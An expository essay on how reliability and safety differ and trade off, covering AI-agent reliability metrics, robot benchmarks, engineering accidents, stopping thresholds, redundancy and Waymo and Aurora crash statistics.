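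Specifying what has to stay stable clears up most of the confusion. A car that crashes twice as often in rain lacks robust safety, even if it completes as many trips as it does in dry weather. If it instead keeps its crash rate steady by pulling over whenever it rains, it lacks robust performance. The same weakness, such as poor vision through wet lenses, could cause either problem, depending on how the designers programmed the car to respond.

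### Reliability and safety in AI agents and robots

Researchers who study AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by using software tools, face the same problem of definition. Rabanser and colleagues propose four dimensions of reliability:

- Consistency is whether repeated runs of the same task give similar results. If a share p of the runs succeeds, the main score is (2p − 1)². It equals 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when it succeeds half the time.
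- Robustness is whether the agent copes with faulty tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions, using the ratio described earlier.
- Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety is 1 minus the probability that the agent breaks a rule multiplied by the average severity of the violations.

The overall reliability score is the average of the first three dimensions. Rabanser and colleagues count safety as a dimension too, but they treat it as a hard constraint and leave it out of the average because a good mean could hide a rare catastrophe.

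Researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on customer-service and general-assistant tasks. Each model attempted each task five times, and the researchers reworded the instructions and made tools fail a fifth of the time. Over that period, accuracy rose much faster than reliability, which improved moderately in customer service and barely at all on the general tasks. Developers have released stronger models since, so the gap may have changed.

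The definitions would need some changes before anyone could apply them to driving. A taxi that abandoned every trip would count as perfectly consistent, because the measure is meant to be independent of ability, but a passenger needs both consistency and ability. The safety score can also hide the rare disasters that worry its designers. On their severity scale, an agent that commits a severe violation in 1 per cent of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a mild violation in 4 per cent. They also report frequency and severity separately, which reveals the difference.

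Rabanser and colleagues exclude availability because, for an AI agent, it depends on the servers. A driverless taxi company cannot exclude it, because its depots, chargers and technicians are part of the service. But the classical formulas suit vehicles better than agents, because a driverless vehicle has a stated domain and a destination that it either reaches or does not, while an agent may receive almost any request in almost any software environment.

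Calls for help are harder to classify. Pan and colleagues say that when an AI system recognises that its reasoning is incomplete and refers the matter to a person, this should count as reliable behaviour. By that standard, a taxi that detects its own confusion at a junction and asks for help has behaved reliably. But a service whose taxis did this at every junction would perform badly, because needing help counts against the service even when asking for it is the right decision.

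In *SafeStage*, a benchmark for robots, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) record separately whether a simulated robot arm completes its task and whether it violates a safety condition. In one of the 97 tasks, the arm must move a coffee can to a plate, but the can is holding up a bottle. If the arm simply moves the can, it completes the task, but the bottle falls. They call this an unsafe success. Their main measure is the share of attempts that are both successful and safe. They warn against reading the violation rate alone, because a robot that rarely acts will have few violations.

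The same method would work for a taxi fleet. Out of 100 trips, 90 might finish without a safety violation and 2 might finish after the car ran a red light. One might end with the car stopped across a tram line, and 7 might end early with the passengers safely at the kerb. The success rate would be 92 per cent, the violation rate 3 per cent and the rate of safe success 90 per cent. Those 7 trips are failures of performance but not of safety, and the operator can identify them only by recording, for every trip, whether the car finished and whether it committed a safety violation.

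## Why neither property guarantees the other

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson, who has worked on the safety of computer-controlled systems for nearly forty years, argues that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". She considers the belief that nobody should get hurt if nothing breaks to be false, though it is one of the most widespread assumptions in engineering. She also argues that safety and reliability sometimes conflict, so an engineer who improves one may damage the other.

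### Accidents in which nothing broke

In engineering, a part fails when it does not meet its specification. Leveson's best-known examples are accidents in which no part failed. As the Mars Polar Lander descended, its landing legs unfolded and produced stray signals, which was normal. But the programmers had been told that such signals would mean the craft had landed, so their software shut down the engines too early and the lander crashed.

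*White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (Leveson, 2003) describes a similar accident at a chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water. Its programmers had instructions to make it sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant. The computer had just added catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It sounded the alarm and held the controls steady, and the reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the atmosphere. A rule to open the water valve before the catalyst valve would have prevented the accident, but more dependable valves would not have.

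The reactor is a better example than the lander for judging driverless cars because it shows that reliable parts can make a dangerous system. Leveson counts any unacceptable loss as an accident, including a lost mission, but the narrower definition in ISO 26262 covers only harm to people. Under that definition, the loss of an unmanned lander is a failure of performance, so it shows only that reliable parts can make an unreliable system.

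A system can also be reliable as a whole and still be unsafe. Leveson's example is a chemical plant that reliably makes its product while releasing toxic material into its surroundings. The plant's mission is to make the product, and not poisoning people nearby is a constraint on how it does so. A taxi's mission is to complete the trip, and the constraint is to avoid endangering anyone on the way.

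Safety depends on the surroundings even when the machine stays the same. In a column for Communications of the ACM, Leveson compares firing a gun in an empty desert with firing the same, equally reliable gun in a crowded shopping mall. Guidance software that had worked safely in the Ariane 4 rocket led to an explosion when engineers reused it in the Ariane 5. A driverless taxi company runs the same kind of risk when it takes proven software to a new city.

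Safety and reliability conflict when improving one worsens the other. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but it may do more damage when it does because the pressure inside is higher. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that a navy could reduce accidents on aircraft carriers by letting only its most experienced pilots land, and only in perfect weather. It would then have few pilots ready for combat. For driverless cars, the most important conflict is between retreating to a safe state and continuing the job at a higher risk of an accident.

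### The four combinations on the road

Four imaginary taxis illustrate the possible combinations.

The safe and reliable taxi keeps a sensible distance from other cars, slows down beside parked vans and completes nearly every trip. When it can't continue, it pulls over at a suitable place.

The reliable but unsafe taxi also completes nearly every trip on time, but it follows other cars too closely to stop safely if the one in front brakes hard. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (Weast, 2020) gives another example, a car that follows traffic law perfectly. It enters a junction on a green light and hits another car whose driver has run the red. The other driver is at fault, but a careful human would have waited.

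A safe but unreliable taxi pulls over at the kerb whenever it meets something unfamiliar, and its passengers have to find another ride. Weast, an engineer at Intel, takes this to the extreme when he writes that the safest automated vehicle would be one that "never leaves the garage". The garaged car is unreliable only if it has a specified job to fail at. If its operator has promised rides, its availability is zero. Its perfect safety record also leaves out the risk to its would-be passengers, who still have to travel and may choose something more dangerous.

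The unsafe and unreliable taxi has a badly aligned radar, so it brakes for obstacles that aren't there and misses some real ones. Realigning the radar would make the taxi both safer and more reliable. Faults like this are one reason the two properties often improve together.

### The reply from reliability engineers

Many reliability engineers agree that the properties differ but think Leveson's rule is misleading in practice. Robert Latino, who used to run a company that helps others investigate failures, argues in *Is There a Direct Correlation Between Reliability & Safety?* (last updated in 2019) that when a plant runs steadily, workers face fewer stops, restarts and unexpected situations that they must correct in a hurry, so they have fewer chances to get hurt.

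Latino quotes Ron Moore, who has six sets of data from different companies in which injuries fell as "overall equipment effectiveness" rose. This standard factory measure combines how much of the time equipment runs, how fast it runs and how much of its output is good. Latino adds 12 years of records from the Arnold Engineering Development Complex, an American test centre, where injuries fell along with maintenance backlogs and unscheduled downtime. Moore has also seen companies improve safety without improving reliability, through protective equipment and stricter procedures, but says they eventually need a steadier process to improve further.

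These data support a correlation, but good management could produce both reliable machines and careful workers, and Moore warns that correlation is not necessarily cause. He also defines "reliability" as a business's ability to deliver its product on time, at reasonable cost and safely, so part of his conclusion is true by definition. After looking through Leveson's chapter, he agreed that a reliable system can be unsafe and a safe one unreliable. Leveson is right about this, and Moore may well be right that reliability and safety usually go together in factories.

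Part of the factory argument applies to driverless fleets. Preventing a breakdown means one less technician working beside moving traffic, and better perception reduces both crashes and needless stops. But a company can also make its cars drive more or less cautiously by changing a few numbers in their software. The safest fleets might therefore also be the most reliable when companies are compared, even though each company still has to trade safety against reliability when it adjusts its own cars. A regulator who used completed trips as a proxy for safety could reward a company for making its cars less cautious.

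### How one threshold trades collisions for needless stops

A calculation with hypothetical numbers shows how this trade-off works. Suppose a car meets 100,000 ambiguous situations in a million miles, such as a shape at the roadside that could be a child or a bin. Of these, 1,000 are real hazards and 99,000 are harmless. The detector scores how likely each situation is to be a hazard, and the car stops if the score is above a threshold. For simplicity, assume that every missed hazard causes a collision.

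| Detector | Hazards missed | Harmless cases that cause a stop | Collisions per million miles | Needless stops per million miles | Miles per needless stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious threshold | 0.1% | 5% | 1 | 4,950 | 202 |
| Bold threshold | 1% | 0.5% | 10 | 495 | 2,020 |
| Better detector | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1 | 495 | 2,020 |

With the same detector, the bold threshold causes ten times as many collisions as the cautious one and a tenth as many needless stops. If needless stops occur at random, 97.6 per cent of five-mile taxi rides would have no needless stops under the cautious threshold, and 99.8 per cent would have none under the bold one. For 240-mile truck runs, the figures would be about 30 and 89 per cent. A level of caution that taxi passengers barely notice could therefore make long-distance freight very slow.

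The cautious car also looks worse than it is. In a million miles, it stops for all but one of the real hazards it meets, but these account for only 999 of its 5,949 stops. About five in six stops are needless because real hazards are so rare. Anyone watching would see mostly needless stops and be tempted to make the car less cautious.

Switching from the cautious threshold to the bold one removes 4,455 needless stops and adds nine collisions, or one collision for every 495 stops avoided. A company that considers a collision worse than 495 needless stops should therefore keep the cautious setting. More generally, if p is the probability that a situation is hazardous, C is the cost of a collision and S is the cost of a needless stop, the car should stop when

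p × C > (1 − p) × S, or equivalently when p > S / (S + C).

If a collision is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should stop whenever the probability of a hazard is above about 0.1 per cent. A car that stops for something 99 per cent likely to be an empty bag may therefore be behaving sensibly.

People who reject such exchange rates could set a maximum collision rate and choose the boldest threshold that stays within it. A limit of two collisions per million miles would rule out the bold setting, however many stops it prevented.

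The better detector avoids the choice because it has as few collisions as the cautious setting and as few needless stops as the bold one. Engineers might achieve this with sharper sensors or more training data from confusing scenes. A car can also slow down gently and look again, but the calculation leaves out this option and treats needless stops as harmless. Weast says that unnecessary braking will not cause a crash if other drivers keep a safe distance, but he also says that human drivers often follow too closely, so some needless stops will be dangerous.

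### The freezing robot problem

A robot can stop needlessly even if it detects everything around it correctly. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the "freezing robot problem", which affects robots that move through crowds. Once a crowd becomes complex enough, the robot's planning software classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes pointless detours.

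*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) shows that even perfect prediction would not guarantee a robot a clear path through a crowd. If the planner is unsure where people will walk, it has to keep clear of a large area around each of them, and these areas soon cover the whole floor. But suppose it knows exactly where everyone will walk, whatever the robot does. The size of the room is fixed, so each extra person still leaves less free space and makes the best remaining path worse, and in a dense enough crowd no clear path remains. Two people walking shoulder to shoulder down a corridor can be enough to block the robot, even if they would gladly step apart to let it through.

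People get through crowds because they make room for each other. Trautman built this into the robot's predictions. His planner starts with a separate forecast of each person's path and of the robot's own, and multiplies their probabilities together. For every pair and every moment, it then multiplies the result by a factor of roughly

1 − α exp(−d² / 2h²),

where d is the distance between the two, h sets the safety margin and α, between 0.9 and 0.99 in his work, sets how strongly they avoid each other. The factor is close to 1 when the two are far apart and falls to between 0.01 and 0.1 if they would collide. The most probable combination of paths is therefore one in which people and robot curve around each other, and the robot follows its part of that combination. If someone does not make room, new observations outweigh the forecast and the robot goes around them. Trautman rejected the simpler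 assumption that everyone will give way to the robot, because it would make the robot aggressive and possibly dangerous.

A robot made 488 runs through a busy cafeteria at the California Institute of Technology to test a cooperative planner, which assumed that people would make room for it. At crowd densities of nearly one person per square metre, this planner performed about as well as people steering the robot remotely. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. In one run, the robot hit a wall while trying to keep out of people's way. Assuming that nobody would make room was meant to be cautious, but it made the robot both less safe and less useful. The result may not carry over fully to cars, because a car that wrongly assumes someone will step aside does far more damage than a slow robot that makes the same mistake.

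People also learn to take advantage of cars that always give way. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026) describes how pedestrians quickly discover that they can push in front of a vehicle that stops for every obstacle, so the vehicle may make little or no progress. It proposes a remedy based on the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each must decide whether to swerve. The researchers fitted this model in real time to the behaviour of people facing a physical autonomous vehicle. The difficulty is that pedestrians have a reason to wait only if they think the car might not stop.

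Engineers still have not eliminated freezing. The survey *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (2026) reports that planners trained by trial and error often freeze in crowds. In one remedy, the robot predicts where it is likely to get stuck and changes speed before it gets there. Another treats collision risk as a penalty to weigh against progress rather than an absolute limit, which could mean accepting more risk. It is hard to tell how well such methods work. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) points out that many demonstrations do not report tests in crowds denser than those used in training.

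### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Drivers face a similar problem when they merge into heavy traffic. A car that waited for a gap so large that nobody else had to slow down might wait for hours. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, present a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which they designed at the driving-technology company Mobileye to prevent crashes without this kind of paralysis. They started from the legal duty to take reasonable care and turned it into mathematics, with five basic rules:

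- Do not hit someone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Treat right of way as something that others give, not something to take.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- Avoid any crash that can be avoided without causing another.

For the rule about hitting someone from behind, they calculate the smallest safe gap between two cars travelling in the same direction:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B.

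Here v is the speed of the rear car and u is the speed of the front car. The rear car takes time ρ to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to a, and then brakes at b or more. The front car brakes at no more than B. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last term is the distance the front car covers. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

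When the gap becomes too small, the rear car must make a "proper response", which means braking at a rate of at least b after the response time, until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. A stopped car may not set off while the gap is too small. These rules prevent rear-end crashes because the gap was still safe just before it became too small, so the rear car has enough room to respond even if the front car brakes as hard as B. The rear car therefore either restores a safe gap or stops without a collision, and the same reasoning applies the next time the gap becomes too small. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves the absence of collisions for this front-to-back part of the model with a computer theorem prover.

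The safe gap depends heavily on B, the hardest that the front car is assumed to brake. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, or 67 miles an hour, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared. The safe gap is then 79 metres. It grows to 135 metres if the front car is assumed to be able to stop instantly, and shrinks to 60 metres if it is assumed to brake by no more than 6 metres per second squared. With cars five metres long, a lane could carry about 770 cars an hour at the longest gap and 1,650 at the shortest. But if the front car brakes harder than assumed, the proof no longer holds and the cars may collide. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and want regulators to help set the values.

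The model deals with hidden dangers in the same way. A car waiting to pull out from behind a building can't see whether another car is approaching, or how fast. If it had to allow for every possible speed, it could never pull out. The model lets it assume a reasonable maximum speed for approaching traffic, so it can creep forward until it has a clear view.

These assumptions stop the car from freezing, but they also change what the proof guarantees. The model rules out collisions if everyone follows the rules, but if someone breaks them, it guarantees only that the car will not be to blame. For example, a car with a green light may pass a pedestrian on the pavement at normal speed. If the pedestrian steps out when the car is too close to stop, the car is "not responsible" under the model, even if the pedestrian dies. A safety standard based on the risk of harm has to count that death. The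 paper argues that no car can avoid every possible crash, since a car surrounded by traffic on a motorway cannot escape if a neighbour swerves into it. Forbidding such situations would mean "staying in the parking lot". This is a good reason not to demand perfection, but a fleet could avoid all blame and still be involved in too many fatal crashes.

Leveson argues that nearly all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements, and that a proof can show only that two formal descriptions agree. Her objection also applies to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, whose requirements include social judgements. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) says the model separates acceptable assertive driving from unacceptable aggressive driving, and argues that such proposals contain ambiguities that are easy to miss until someone states the proposals in formal logic. The proof also assumes that the car perceives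 its surroundings correctly, so a car that follows the rules perfectly will still brake for an obstacle that it detects but that isn't there.

### What redundancy can buy

One way to improve a car's perception is to give it two channels that can each detect obstacles independently. Weast suggests using cameras for one and radar and lidar together for the other, so that the car can still detect obstacles if mud covers a camera lens.

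Suppose that each channel is working 99 per cent of the time and that their faults are independent. If the car needs both channels in order to drive, it is available for

0.99 × 0.99 = 98.01 per cent of the time.

If either channel is enough, it is available for

1 − 0.01 × 0.01 = 99.99 per cent of the time.

Over a year of continuous service, a car that needs both channels to drive would be out of action for about 174 hours, compared with less than an hour for a car that can drive on either. But a car that keeps driving on one channel has nothing to check that channel against, so requiring both favours safety over availability. The fail-operational designs described earlier depend on a backup that is good enough to drive alone.

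The rule for combining the channels' reports also matters when both channels are working. Suppose each channel misses 1 per cent of hazards and raises a false alarm in 0.5 per cent of harmless situations, as in the bold setting of the earlier example. If the car stops when either channel reports an obstacle, it misses a hazard only when both channels miss it, but a false alarm from either one stops it. If the car stops only when both channels report an obstacle, it stops needlessly only when both raise a false alarm, but it misses a hazard whenever either channel does. With three channels, the car can follow the majority.

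| Rule for stopping | Hazards missed | False alarms | Collisions per million miles | Needless stops per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel only | 1% | 0.5% | 10 | 495 |
| Either of two channels reports an obstacle | 0.01% | 0.9975% | 0.1 | 988 |
| Both of two channels report an obstacle | 1.99% | 0.0025% | 19.9 | 2.5 |
| At least two of three channels report an obstacle | 0.03% | 0.0075% | 0.3 | 7.4 |

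Stopping when either channel reports an obstacle cuts collisions by 99% but roughly doubles the needless stops. It still produces fewer of both than the single cautious detector, which had one collision and 4,950 needless stops. Requiring both channels to agree almost eliminates needless stops but nearly doubles the collisions. Stopping when at least two of three channels report an obstacle greatly reduces both, but requires a third set of equipment.

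All these figures assume that the channels make mistakes independently. Suppose instead that a tenth of each channel's misses happen in situations where both fail, such as when a person wears a costume that appears in neither channel's training data. Stopping when either channel reports an obstacle would then lead to about 1.1 collisions per million miles, about eleven times as many as with independent channels but still far fewer than the 10 with a single channel.

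Dulac and colleagues describe a three-engined airliner that lost oil pressure in all its engines on one flight because mechanics had left the sealing rings off all three oil plugs. They write that redundancy protects against random failures but not against design errors. If two computers had controlled the English reactor, both would have kept the cooling water flowing at a low rate because they would have followed the same instruction.

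How long faults last also matters. Weast calculates that if each channel fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours, both will fail together only once in 100 million hours. He multiplies the two hourly probabilities, which works only if failures are brief. If mud stays on a lens for 24 hours and the car keeps driving, the other channel could fail at any point during that day. If faults in either channel last a day, both would be down together about once in two million hours, roughly fifty times as often as Weast calculates. The car can reduce this risk by detecting the dirty lens and ending its trip early, but each time it does, a passenger has to find another ride.

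## Measuring safety when serious crashes are rare

The standard measure of harm from a driverless fleet is crashes per million miles, compared with the rate for human drivers on similar roads in the same places. Researchers count crashes separately by severity because the most frequent ones are trivial. In 41 per cent of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than one mile an hour. Crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag are better evidence of danger, but they are much rarer. Fatal crashes are so rare that even the largest fleet has barely driven far enough to measure their rate.

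Both sides of the comparison also need the same unit. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver crashed after 100. A company that records only its own cars' miles and crashes is measuring crashed vehicles, so the human figure must count vehicles too. In 2022, American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing a fleet with the lower number would make it look nearly twice as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as it is.

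### Matching, under-reporting and fault

A fleet's crash rate can depend more on where it drives than on how well it drives. Suppose human drivers in a city have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs. If they do a fifth of their driving downtown, their average across the city is 2.8. A taxi fleet that drives as well as they do, but does 70 per cent of its driving downtown, would have an expected rate of 4.8. If the fleet's actual rate is 2.4, that is 14 per cent below the city average but 50 per cent below the rate for human drivers with the same mix of downtown and suburban driving.

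To account for location, Waymo divides each area into small map cells and weights the human crash rate in each cell by the miles its cars drive there. It excludes freeways and counts only passenger vehicles. The resulting benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo cannot adjust for time of day because the public mileage figures are annual averages, though it has found that crash rates are generally higher late at night.

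Under-reporting mostly affects data on human drivers. The regulator NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to police, whereas driverless-car companies must report all of theirs. Waymo therefore divides the human injury-crash rate by 0.68, which raises it by almost half. Without that correction, Waymo's 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent. Waymo does not make this correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

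*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. It took the opposite approach, leaving the police figures unchanged and removing the driverless crashes that an ordinary driver would not have reported. The researchers read the companies' accounts of 736 crashes between 2021 and 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police, disregarding the expensive sensors and the company's fame. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22 per cent.

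Driverless companies tow cars that are barely damaged but cannot resume driving, so a tow is a less objective sign of a serious crash than it seems. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, counted 791 crashes in federal data after which only the automated vehicle needed a tow, and 159 after which the other vehicle did. When any tow counted as serious, reversing crashes made up about ten times as large a share of serious crashes for automated vehicles as for human drivers, but no serious reversing crashes remained when only the other vehicle's tow counted. The first method had counted performance failures, in which a car could not resume driving, as safety failures.

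Counting only at-fault crashes changes the result even more. Teoh and colleagues found 64 reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, a rate 68 per cent below human drivers'. They judged that the Waymo car was, or may have been, the main contributor in ten of them. A company that compared only those ten with all human crashes could advertise a reduction of 95 per cent. Waymo avoids this by counting crashes regardless of blame. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, such as a collision between two vehicles behind it, because police databases do not list untouched vehicles either.

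Judgements of fault also depend on who describes the crash. Jang used a language model to determine from the operators' accounts which vehicle had struck the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other, but the model identified it as the striking vehicle in only seven. Jang concludes that the operators' framing biased the model's answers. Independent reviews can help, and they have tended to favour Waymo. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault* reviewed 45 serious crashes, and the one most clearly Waymo's fault resulted from a mechanical failure.

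A car that brakes for no reason can cause a crash for which the driver behind gets the blame. If driverless cars often braked needlessly, other vehicles would hit them from behind unusually often. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars were hit from behind 40 per cent less often than human-driven ones, although the 95 per cent interval runs from 65 per cent less to 3 per cent more. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front 91 per cent less often than human-driven ones did. These results show no sign that needless braking has caused Waymo's cars to be hit from behind more often than human-driven ones, but Waymo's advantage is much larger in crashes where its car hits the vehicle in front.

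### What a record without crashes can prove

A company with no crashes does not have a crash rate of zero, because it may simply not have driven far enough. By the reliability formula given earlier, a vehicle that averages p crashes per mile has this probability of driving n miles without one:

exp(−pn).

To find the highest crash rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5 per cent:

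exp(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n.

If the true rate were higher than 3/n, n miles without a serious crash would occur less than 5 per cent of the time. Statisticians therefore call 3/n a 95 per cent upper bound on the rate, which could be far lower. The rule assumes a constant rate, so a major software update or a move to a new city weakens the case for counting older miles.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock used this reasoning to calculate how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. The US road death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which the vehicles would have to drive without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death along the way would raise the requirement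 to about 435 million miles.

Driving 275 million miles without a death would show only that the vehicles' death rate was no worse than that of human drivers. To measure a death rate to within 20 per cent, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. If a fleet's death rate were 20 per cent below the human one, they would need 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that it was better. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the injury rate was no worse than the human one. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not establish safety before launch by test-driving alone.

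Driverless trucks are still early in this process. Aurora (2026) reported "hundreds of thousands of driverless miles with zero Aurora Driver-attributed collisions" in its results for the second quarter of 2026. Paxton gives a more exact figure of 440,000 miles by June, which is consistent with the total of more than 250,000 in January reported in Aurora's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026). Under the 3/n rule, zero attributed collisions in 440,000 miles rules out only rates above about one per 147,000 miles.

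That is a weak result. An average American vehicle is in a police-reported crash about once every 300,000 miles, so an average driver would have nearly a one-in-four chance of covering 440,000 miles without one. Trucks on motorways may well crash less often, which would make a clean record even less remarkable. Aurora's count of zero also excludes any collision that the company attributes to someone else, so it isn't directly comparable with Waymo's totals. Aurora's *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) says that its newer trucks will run "without a partner-requested observer", which implies that someone was aboard for at least some of the earlier miles.

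Aurora's record is consistent with both excellent and ordinary driving. About 900,000 crash-free miles would bring the upper bound on its crash rate down to the American average. The same comparison for deaths would require 275 million miles without one, which would take about nine years if the company reached its target of 200 trucks and each drove 150,000 miles a year.

### Waymo's crash record

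Waymo has driven far enough to support much stronger claims. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares its crashes with those average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. In the table below, the crash counts are calculated from Waymo's published differences and rates, and the intervals exclude uncertainty in the human benchmark.

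| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 85–97% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Injury crash with a motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 82% | 63–92% |

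Waymo's record shows a larger reduction for pedestrians than for injury crashes as a whole. Koopman and Widen's hypothetical fleet, by contrast, cut total deaths but killed more pedestrians.

The largest reduction, 95 per cent for serious-injury crashes, is based on the fewest crashes, only three. Waymo counts a serious injury only if a police report confirms it, and marks the case as unknown if it cannot get the report in time. If two unknown cases turned out to be serious, the total would rise to five and the reduction would fall to 91 per cent. The conclusion would hardly change, but Waymo's estimated rate of serious-injury crashes would rise by two thirds.

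The improvement also varies by crash type. At junctions, Waymo had 15 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 404. It had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with an expected 169 for human drivers. Front-to-rear crashes now account for nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

The peer-reviewed version of this comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), used the same basic design over 56.7 million miles and sorted crashes into 11 types. According to Jang's summary of the results, the largest reduction was also in junction crashes.

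### What the critics dispute

Waymo's researchers have an interest in the outcome. The company replies that it publishes its method in journals and releases the crash identifiers and mileage that others need to repeat the calculations. The study by Teoh and colleagues addresses the concern better, because outsiders chose the benchmark and judged the crashes. It found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, with an interval of 68 to 89 per cent, almost the same as Waymo's 82 per cent.

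This agreement is more impressive because the underlying rates differ so much. Waymo puts human injury crashes at 3.77 per million miles and its own at 0.67, while Teoh and colleagues put them at 1.49 and 0.28. Waymo adds unreported crashes to the human rate and includes minor injuries in its own, so both of its rates are about two and a half times as high as theirs. The percentage reduction is nearly the same because each team treated human and Waymo crashes consistently.

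The choice of benchmark matters more within a single city. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, while the rates in *Rise of the machines* imply 76 per cent fewer. Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS used the average for the whole urban region, whereas Waymo gave more weight to the places where its cars drive, which tend to be busier. Waymo's approach is better for judging how well its cars drive if the local crash and mileage data are accurate. For all police-reportable crashes in San Francisco, including those without injuries, Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of only 35 per cent.

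Outsiders still depend on Waymo for basic facts. Teoh and colleagues used the company's own mileage and crash descriptions, and they could not calculate a rate for any other company because none published enough mileage, which federal rules do not require. An error in Waymo's mileage could distort both studies, but its injury rate would match the human rate only if the company had driven about a fifth of the miles it reports. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) argues that the federal reporting system needs to improve before anyone can use it to monitor a much larger fleet continuously.

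Another objection is that the human average includes drunk, distracted and reckless drivers. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that dividing crashes by miles does not make a comparison valid if the benchmark is wrong, and Teoh and colleagues caution that beating the human average does not make a fleet "safe". Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on traffic as it exists, and that nobody has reliable mileage data for sober, attentive drivers alone. Even if removing bad drivers cut the human injury rate in half, a fairly large correction, Waymo's rate would still be about 64 per cent lower.

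Waymo's cars are also newer than average, so their brakes and other safety equipment could explain part of the difference. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92 per cent fewer bodily-injury insurance claims than the general driving population and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of the latest cars. Newer equipment therefore seems to explain very little of the difference. The reinsurer Swiss Re led that work, but in collaboration with Waymo.

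Empty cars create a more serious distortion because their crashes involve fewer people who could be hurt. About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied were empty. Jang examined 167 of the more serious driverless crashes and found that someone was hurt in 14 per cent of those with an empty automated vehicle and 44 per cent of those with an occupied one. The figure for comparable human crashes was 66 per cent. Occupancy explained about 42 per cent of the gap in severity. Waymo answers that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that airbag crashes have fallen by as much as injury crashes. This is a strong reply because empty seats cannot explain the fall in airbag crashes.

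The safety record cannot support claims about all driving. According to Quartz (2026), analysts object that it comes from mapped city roads. A benchmark from the same roads makes the comparison fair for them, but the result may not hold on freeways or in snow.

The largest gap in the evidence is on deaths. Waymo counts fatal crashes in its serious-injury category but does not report them separately, saying it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes up to the end of 2024. At the rate for human drivers in their data, about one would be expected in 50 million miles, so finding none was unsurprising.

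Over 271 million miles, the same human rate would produce about six. Waymo's total would now have to be zero or one to be significantly better than average. If its true rate were half the human one, it would have only a one-in-five chance of a total that low. Waymo is therefore right that a test today could easily miss a real improvement, but this is not a good reason to withhold the count, because readers can understand a small number with a wide interval.

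### Warning signs before a crash

Pooling all of Waymo's miles also hides differences between software releases. Waymo says dividing the record into smaller pieces would leave too few crashes in each. A new release would have to drive about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash to rule out a rate as high as the human benchmark of 0.21 per million miles. If the release were dangerous, people would be hurt while the company waited for the evidence.

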